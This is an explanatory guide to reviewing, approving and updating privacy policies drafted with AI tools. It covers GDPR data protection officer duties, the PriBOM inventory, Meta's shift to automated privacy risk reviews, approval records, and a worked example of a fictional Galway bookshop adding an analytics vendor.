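The people who supplied the facts check the draft because drafting can change what those facts mean. Suppose an engineer reports that a program removes names and addresses from closed accounts after 24 months, and the AI tool writes "We delete your data 24 months after you close your account." A lawyer would have no reason to object, but the engineer would know that the order history stays in the database.

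How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If an engineer and a contract manager disagree about whether a supplier receives customers' addresses, someone should check by recording the traffic. If a lawyer doubts that legitimate interests can justify a marketing plan, the lawyer explains the risk and a director decides whether to drop the plan. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 describes a formal process in which teams that could not agree on a product's privacy risks had to take the question to senior product and policy managers, and ultimately to the chief executive.

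The person who signs needs the power to delay a feature or change a practice. Someone who can change only the wording will resolve every conflict by rewording the policy, even when the company should stop what it is doing.

In a small business, one person does most of this. The owner of Quayside Books, the fictional shop in Galway, can make the request, run the tool and sign the result. The web developer should still check the technical statements, and an outside lawyer should check the legal ones, because the owner is unlikely to notice their own misunderstandings.

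### What the data protection officer can and cannot do

Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer, including public authorities and companies whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly on a large scale. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer advises the controller and its staff, monitors their compliance and is the regulator's point of contact. Approving the privacy policy is not among these tasks, although the officer may know the law better than anyone else in the company. The controller remains responsible for the policy, whatever the officer thought of it.

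Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer properly and in good time, so sending over a finished policy on the morning of publication is not enough. The organisation may not tell the officer what conclusions to reach, and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing their job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

The officer may have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interests. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a conflict can exist where those duties involve deciding why and how personal data is processed. For example, an officer who also ran the marketing department might decide to use order histories for advertising, and would then have to judge independently whether that use was lawful. European regulators' guidelines name the heads of marketing, human resources and IT among the posts that may conflict with the role.

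Drafting the policy is less clear-cut. An officer who writes down the retention period a sales director chose is not deciding how the company uses data, but one who picks a period because the form was blank comes close to doing so. Even without a legal conflict, an officer who drafts the whole policy has to monitor their own work, so it is safer for someone else to draft it and for the officer to comment. If the person signing rejects the officer's advice, the approval record should give the reason.

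### PriBOM, an inventory that several roles fill in

A development team needs somewhere to keep its answers between versions of the policy. In *Privacy Bills of Materials (PriBOM)*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose a shared table for mobile apps. They modelled it on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components.

PriBOM has an entry for each element on the app's screen, such as a button or menu item. Tao and colleagues chose screen elements because designers and lawyers can recognise a button more easily than a function in the code. Each entry identifies the element and lists the code it runs, the phone permissions that code needs and the outside libraries involved. It also includes the matching passages from the privacy policy and the app store's privacy label.

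Software can fill in much of the table in advance. It reads the compiled app, works out which functions a tap on the button could call, and matches those functions to Android permissions and types of data. The researchers show the result for an entry from a real mobile game, Lep's World 2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Screen element | A menu item named "action_share" |
| Code that responds to it | A function in AppLovin's "mediation debugger" |
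| Permission | Approximate location |
| How the code gets the data | It asks Android for the phone's last known location |
| Outside library | javax.inject, version 1, from 2009 |
| Privacy policy | "with your permission we may collect your geo-location information to optimize user experience" |
| App store label | Approximate location, optional, for app functionality, analytics, and advertising or marketing |

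The engineer sees this entry first and has to check it, because the analysis shows only that the code could read the location. AppLovin is an advertising technology company, but the library field lists only javax.inject, a general programming aid. The function also seems to belong to a screen for testing adverts. The engineer should find out whether players can open that screen and whether AppLovin's software reads the location anywhere else.

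The lawyer then compares the last two rows. The label lists advertising as a purpose, but the quoted policy passage mentions only the user's experience. The lawyer has to check whether another part of the policy covers advertising. Tao and colleagues use the entry to explain the format and do not discuss these discrepancies.

If the engineer confirms that AppLovin uses the location to choose adverts, the lawyer could approve a more exact sentence: "If you allow it, our advertising partner AppLovin uses your approximate location to choose the ads you see." The team publishes the sentence and copies it into the entry, so an engineer who later removes AppLovin's software can find the sentence that needs to change. The team can also follow the links in the other direction, from a complaint about a button to the code behind it.

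Because the inventory is organised by screen elements, it can miss data that an app collects in the background, as the researchers acknowledge. It also has no fields for retention periods or legal bases, although a team can add them.

There is no evidence yet that PriBOM makes policies more accurate. Tao and colleagues showed the design to 150 people with experience in software development, including 13 from legal teams, and asked how far they agreed with 26 favourable statements about it. Most (125) agreed that it would help different roles communicate about privacy, but none had used it on a project, and people tend to agree with favourable statements in surveys. Legal staff gave it 4.31 out of 5 for raising privacy awareness, while interface designers, whose screens the table depends on, gave it 3.82. One project manager said it "seems like a lot of effort to get started and to maintain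 it". Maintenance is a serious concern because reviewers may trust an entry that nobody has updated.

### How organisations divide the work

Little is known about how ordinary organisations divide this work. Pan and colleagues found only five research papers that treat producing a privacy document as a job for several roles. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than a quarter of developers have access to a security expert. No published survey appears to measure how often a lawyer reads an AI-drafted privacy policy before publication.

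Meta is the best-documented case of a company automating privacy checks. These checks cover new products and features, not the drafting of Meta's privacy policy, but they are a useful comparison because Meta also had to decide which answers software may give and when a person has to review them.

In 2024 Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, and a team of privacy experts from several departments assessed each project before launch. In May 2025 NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported on internal documents under which software would handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including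 those with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to ask for that review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people still handled "novel and complex issues". The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland.

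Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought that working both quickly and well required more AI, provided people checked it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argued more broadly in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that reviewers need expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect.

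In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reported that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would then audit, and that people would continue to review high-risk or novel ones. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions against blaming AI for the cuts, since the published parts of the company's memo mention automation and standard processes but not AI. It also suggests that the reorganisation would merge the data protection officer's office with other compliance teams. If so, Meta would still have to protect the officer's independence under Article 38.

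By March 2026 the new system was in use. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief privacy officer for products, writes that AI fills in the initial forms, finds relevant legal requirements and usually makes the first assessment. Experts check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on new and serious problems. Meta aims to make manual review the fallback. Protti describes the results as faster and more accurate but gives no error rates, and does not say whether experts check every assessment or only some.

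Meta's *Privacy progress update*, a later edition of the company's public account, reports 1,800 reviews a month. It describes hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time after a request. When a new product falls outside them, senior experts make the critical decisions, which Meta then turns into requirements for later cases.

This is a sensible way to use experts, and it would suit a privacy policy too, but it can fail when staff don't recognise that a case is new. Under the 2025 plan, the people who wanted to launch the product helped to decide whether it needed closer review. It is safer to decide in advance which changes to a privacy policy must go to a lawyer, such as every new recipient, country or use of children's data, and to audit a sample of the changes that staff call routine.

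Meta's reviews are also part of a long dispute with American regulators. In 2012 the FTC sued the company for telling users they could limit who saw their information, even though Meta still shared it with third parties. Current and former employees told NPR that the resulting agreement made product reviews compulsory. A further settlement cost Meta $5 billion and requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. Meta's lawyer has since argued that only a federal court, not the FTC, has authority over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Neither case shows whether automated reviews catch as many problems as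 the experts did.

### What the approval record should hold

An organisation that has to show how it checked its policy needs more than a signed copy. The entries below are for an invented version of Quayside Books' policy.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7, with a saved copy of the exact text |
| Sources | Data inventory of 3 March, courier contract, official GDPR text downloaded on 2 March |
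| Tool | Name and model version, with the instructions and answers it received |
| Changes | Each sentence that differs from version 6, who changed it and why |
| Checks | The developer checked the recipients; the lawyer checked the legal basis |
| Dismissed warnings | The tool reported that no EU representative is named; the shop is in Ireland and does not need one |
| Open warnings | The courier has not confirmed when it deletes addresses; the policy makes no claim about this |
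| Approver | The owner's name, the date and time, and what the owner read |

If the shop later discovers that one version of the model invents retention periods, it can use the record to find the policies it drafted with that version. Old versions of the policy are also worth keeping, since a customer or regulator may ask what the policy said on the day of a particular order.

Open warnings need the most care, so the approver should see them beside the sentences they affect, with the name of the person resolving each one. A warning about something the law requires, such as a missing legal basis, should prevent publication. Legal advice may belong in a separate file, because in some countries a company can lose the right to keep it confidential by circulating it widely.

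### When the signature becomes a formality

Sign-off often loses its value gradually. For example, a director receives a long policy an hour before a launch and assumes that the lawyer has read it. The lawyer read only the legal statements and assumed that the engineers had checked the rest. The engineers answered a questionnaire and never saw the draft. The policy is then approved without anyone having compared the text with the systems it describes.

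Some of this shows in the record. If the director opened a new policy containing 120 claims at 4.50 pm and approved it at 5 pm, the director had an average of five seconds per claim. Other signs are approvals dated after publication, warnings dismissed without a reason, and unopened evidence files. A long run of drafts without corrections can also be a sign. If a reviewer normally finds an error in one draft out of three, the chance of ten clean drafts in a row is less than 2%, unless the drafts have improved.

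Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A director can properly approve a corrected phone number in a minute, and a better drafting tool will produce more drafts that need no changes. If managers treat a lack of corrections as proof of carelessness, reviewers will start making unnecessary corrections. The signs are more useful for choosing which reviews to repeat or test with planted errors.

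A director who signs "I approve this policy" is vouching for things they cannot know. They can honestly sign a narrower statement: "I have read the changes and the open warnings, I have decided that we will use data for these purposes, and I rely on the named reviewers for the rest." Each reviewer then signs for the part they have checked.

### What should trigger an update

Most changes that make a policy false happen outside the document. Pan and colleagues argue that code changes should systematically trigger updates to privacy documents. They add that AI coding tools worsen the problem because developers can build features faster than anyone reviews their effect on privacy.

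| Change | How the organisation can notice it |
|---|---|
| The code asks for a new permission, stores a new type of data or contacts a new outside server | An automatic check before each release |
| Someone alters or switches off a deletion routine | An alert when the routine changes or fails to run |
| A supplier adds a subcontractor or moves data to another country | A shared mailbox for suppliers' notices, with a named person who reads it |
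| A legislature, regulator or court changes the rules | A legal update service, with a lawyer to decide what applies |
| Staff want to use existing data for a new purpose | A question in the form that starts any new project |

The last change may leave no trace in the code, so the organisation depends on staff to report it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* distinguishes older compliance tools, in which people write the rules that trigger an action, from newer ones that use a trained model to look for problems. The two suit different triggers. A fixed rule reports every new outside server the same way, while a model can detect a change in a supplier's revised contract that no rule covers. Meta uses AI to follow changes in hundreds of data protection laws, according to Protti, but a small shop needs to follow only a few.

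Organisations should also review the policy on fixed dates, in case a trigger fails. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to update their policies at least once every 12 months. Parts of such a policy describe the preceding 12 months, so they can go out of date even if the business changes nothing. For example, a company that stopped selling data in January 2026 must still disclose those sales when it updates its policy that June, but not when it updates the policy in June 2027. A review has to check the policy's content as well as change the date at the top. An annual review is too slow to be the only safeguard, because changes spread evenly through the year would wait an average of six months for review.

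Software can compare the old and new drafts and highlight every altered word, but this comparison misses sentences that stayed the same and are no longer true. To find those, the organisation needs to link each sentence to the inventory entries that support it, so that a change to an entry marks every sentence that relies on it. A sentence such as "Only our courier receives your address" has to be linked to the whole list of recipients, including any that the shop adds later.

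If a language model drafts the update, it should return only the passages that need to change. A model that rewrites the whole policy may alter sentences that a lawyer has already approved, so someone would have to check all the approved sentences again.

### A new analytics vendor

Suppose the owner of Quayside Books chooses an American analytics company to find out which pages visitors read. The change affects six existing sentences in the policy, although it may seem to need only one new name in the list of recipients.

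| Existing sentence | Effect of the new vendor | Who settles the new text |
|---|---|---|
| "We collect your name, address, email address and order history." | Incomplete, because the vendor also collects pages viewed, type of device and IP address | The developer, from a traffic recording |
| "We use your data to deliver orders and, if you agree, to send you offers." | Needs another purpose and its legal basis | The owner decides the purpose; the lawyer confirms that analytics cookies need consent |
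| "Only our courier, payment provider and newsletter service receive your data." | False | The developer and the owner, from the traffic recording and the contract |
| "Our newsletter service stores email addresses in the United States under standard contract clauses." | Still true, but the policy must also cover the new transfer and its safeguard | The lawyer, from the contract |
| "We delete your data two years after you close your account." | Does not cover visitors without an account, whose data the vendor keeps for 14 months | The developer, from the vendor's settings |
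| "To withdraw your consent, click 'unsubscribe' in any email." | Does not stop the analytics | The developer, who adds a cookie setting and tests it |

A tool told only to add the vendor's name might correct the third sentence and leave the other five alone. The owner would then see a single, correct change. Rerunning the completeness check would help with the missing transfer and legal basis, but would not detect that the unsubscribe link has no effect on analytics.

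The owner can get many of the facts by sending the vendor a list of questions. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes an inventory for outside software components that would work as a starting point for the list. The inventory records what data a component collects, from where, for what purpose, how often and under what conditions, and how the component stores and protects the data. The lawyer also needs to know whether the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, because the vendor may then be a controller itself.

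The developer tests the service before launch and finds that its default settings also record what visitors type into the shop's search box. Some customers search for books about an illness. The policy could disclose that searches are recorded, but the owner has no use for the search terms and switches the recording off. The developer repeats the test and updates the inventory, the lawyer checks the new passages, and the owner signs the policy. The shop publishes the policy before switching the analytics on, and it runs them only for visitors who agree.

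### Correcting a published error

Three months later, a vendor update switches the recording of search terms back on, and the developer notices after six weeks. The published policy is wrong during that time because it does not mention search terms.

Adding the missing words would make the policy match the practice, but visitors never agreed to the recording. The shop should first switch off the recording and ask the vendor to delete the search terms it collected. The policy then becomes accurate again without a change to its text. The lawyer still has to consider whether to tell the affected visitors or the regulator, since some searches may reveal information about health.

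If the text itself is wrong, the organisation should correct it at once rather than waiting for the next annual review, and add a dated note of what changed. The same mistake may appear in translations, the cookie notice or an app store label. A correction applies only from the date it is published, so it cannot justify what the organisation did with people's data under the old wording. The FTC warned in 2024 that companies may break the law by quietly changing their terms to allow looser data practices, especially if they apply the change to data they already hold.

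The shop archives the incorrect version and records that the error occurred because the developer had tested the vendor's service only before launch. The statements about recipients, retention and consent are based on the same tests, so the developer rechecks them all and schedules a new test after each vendor update.
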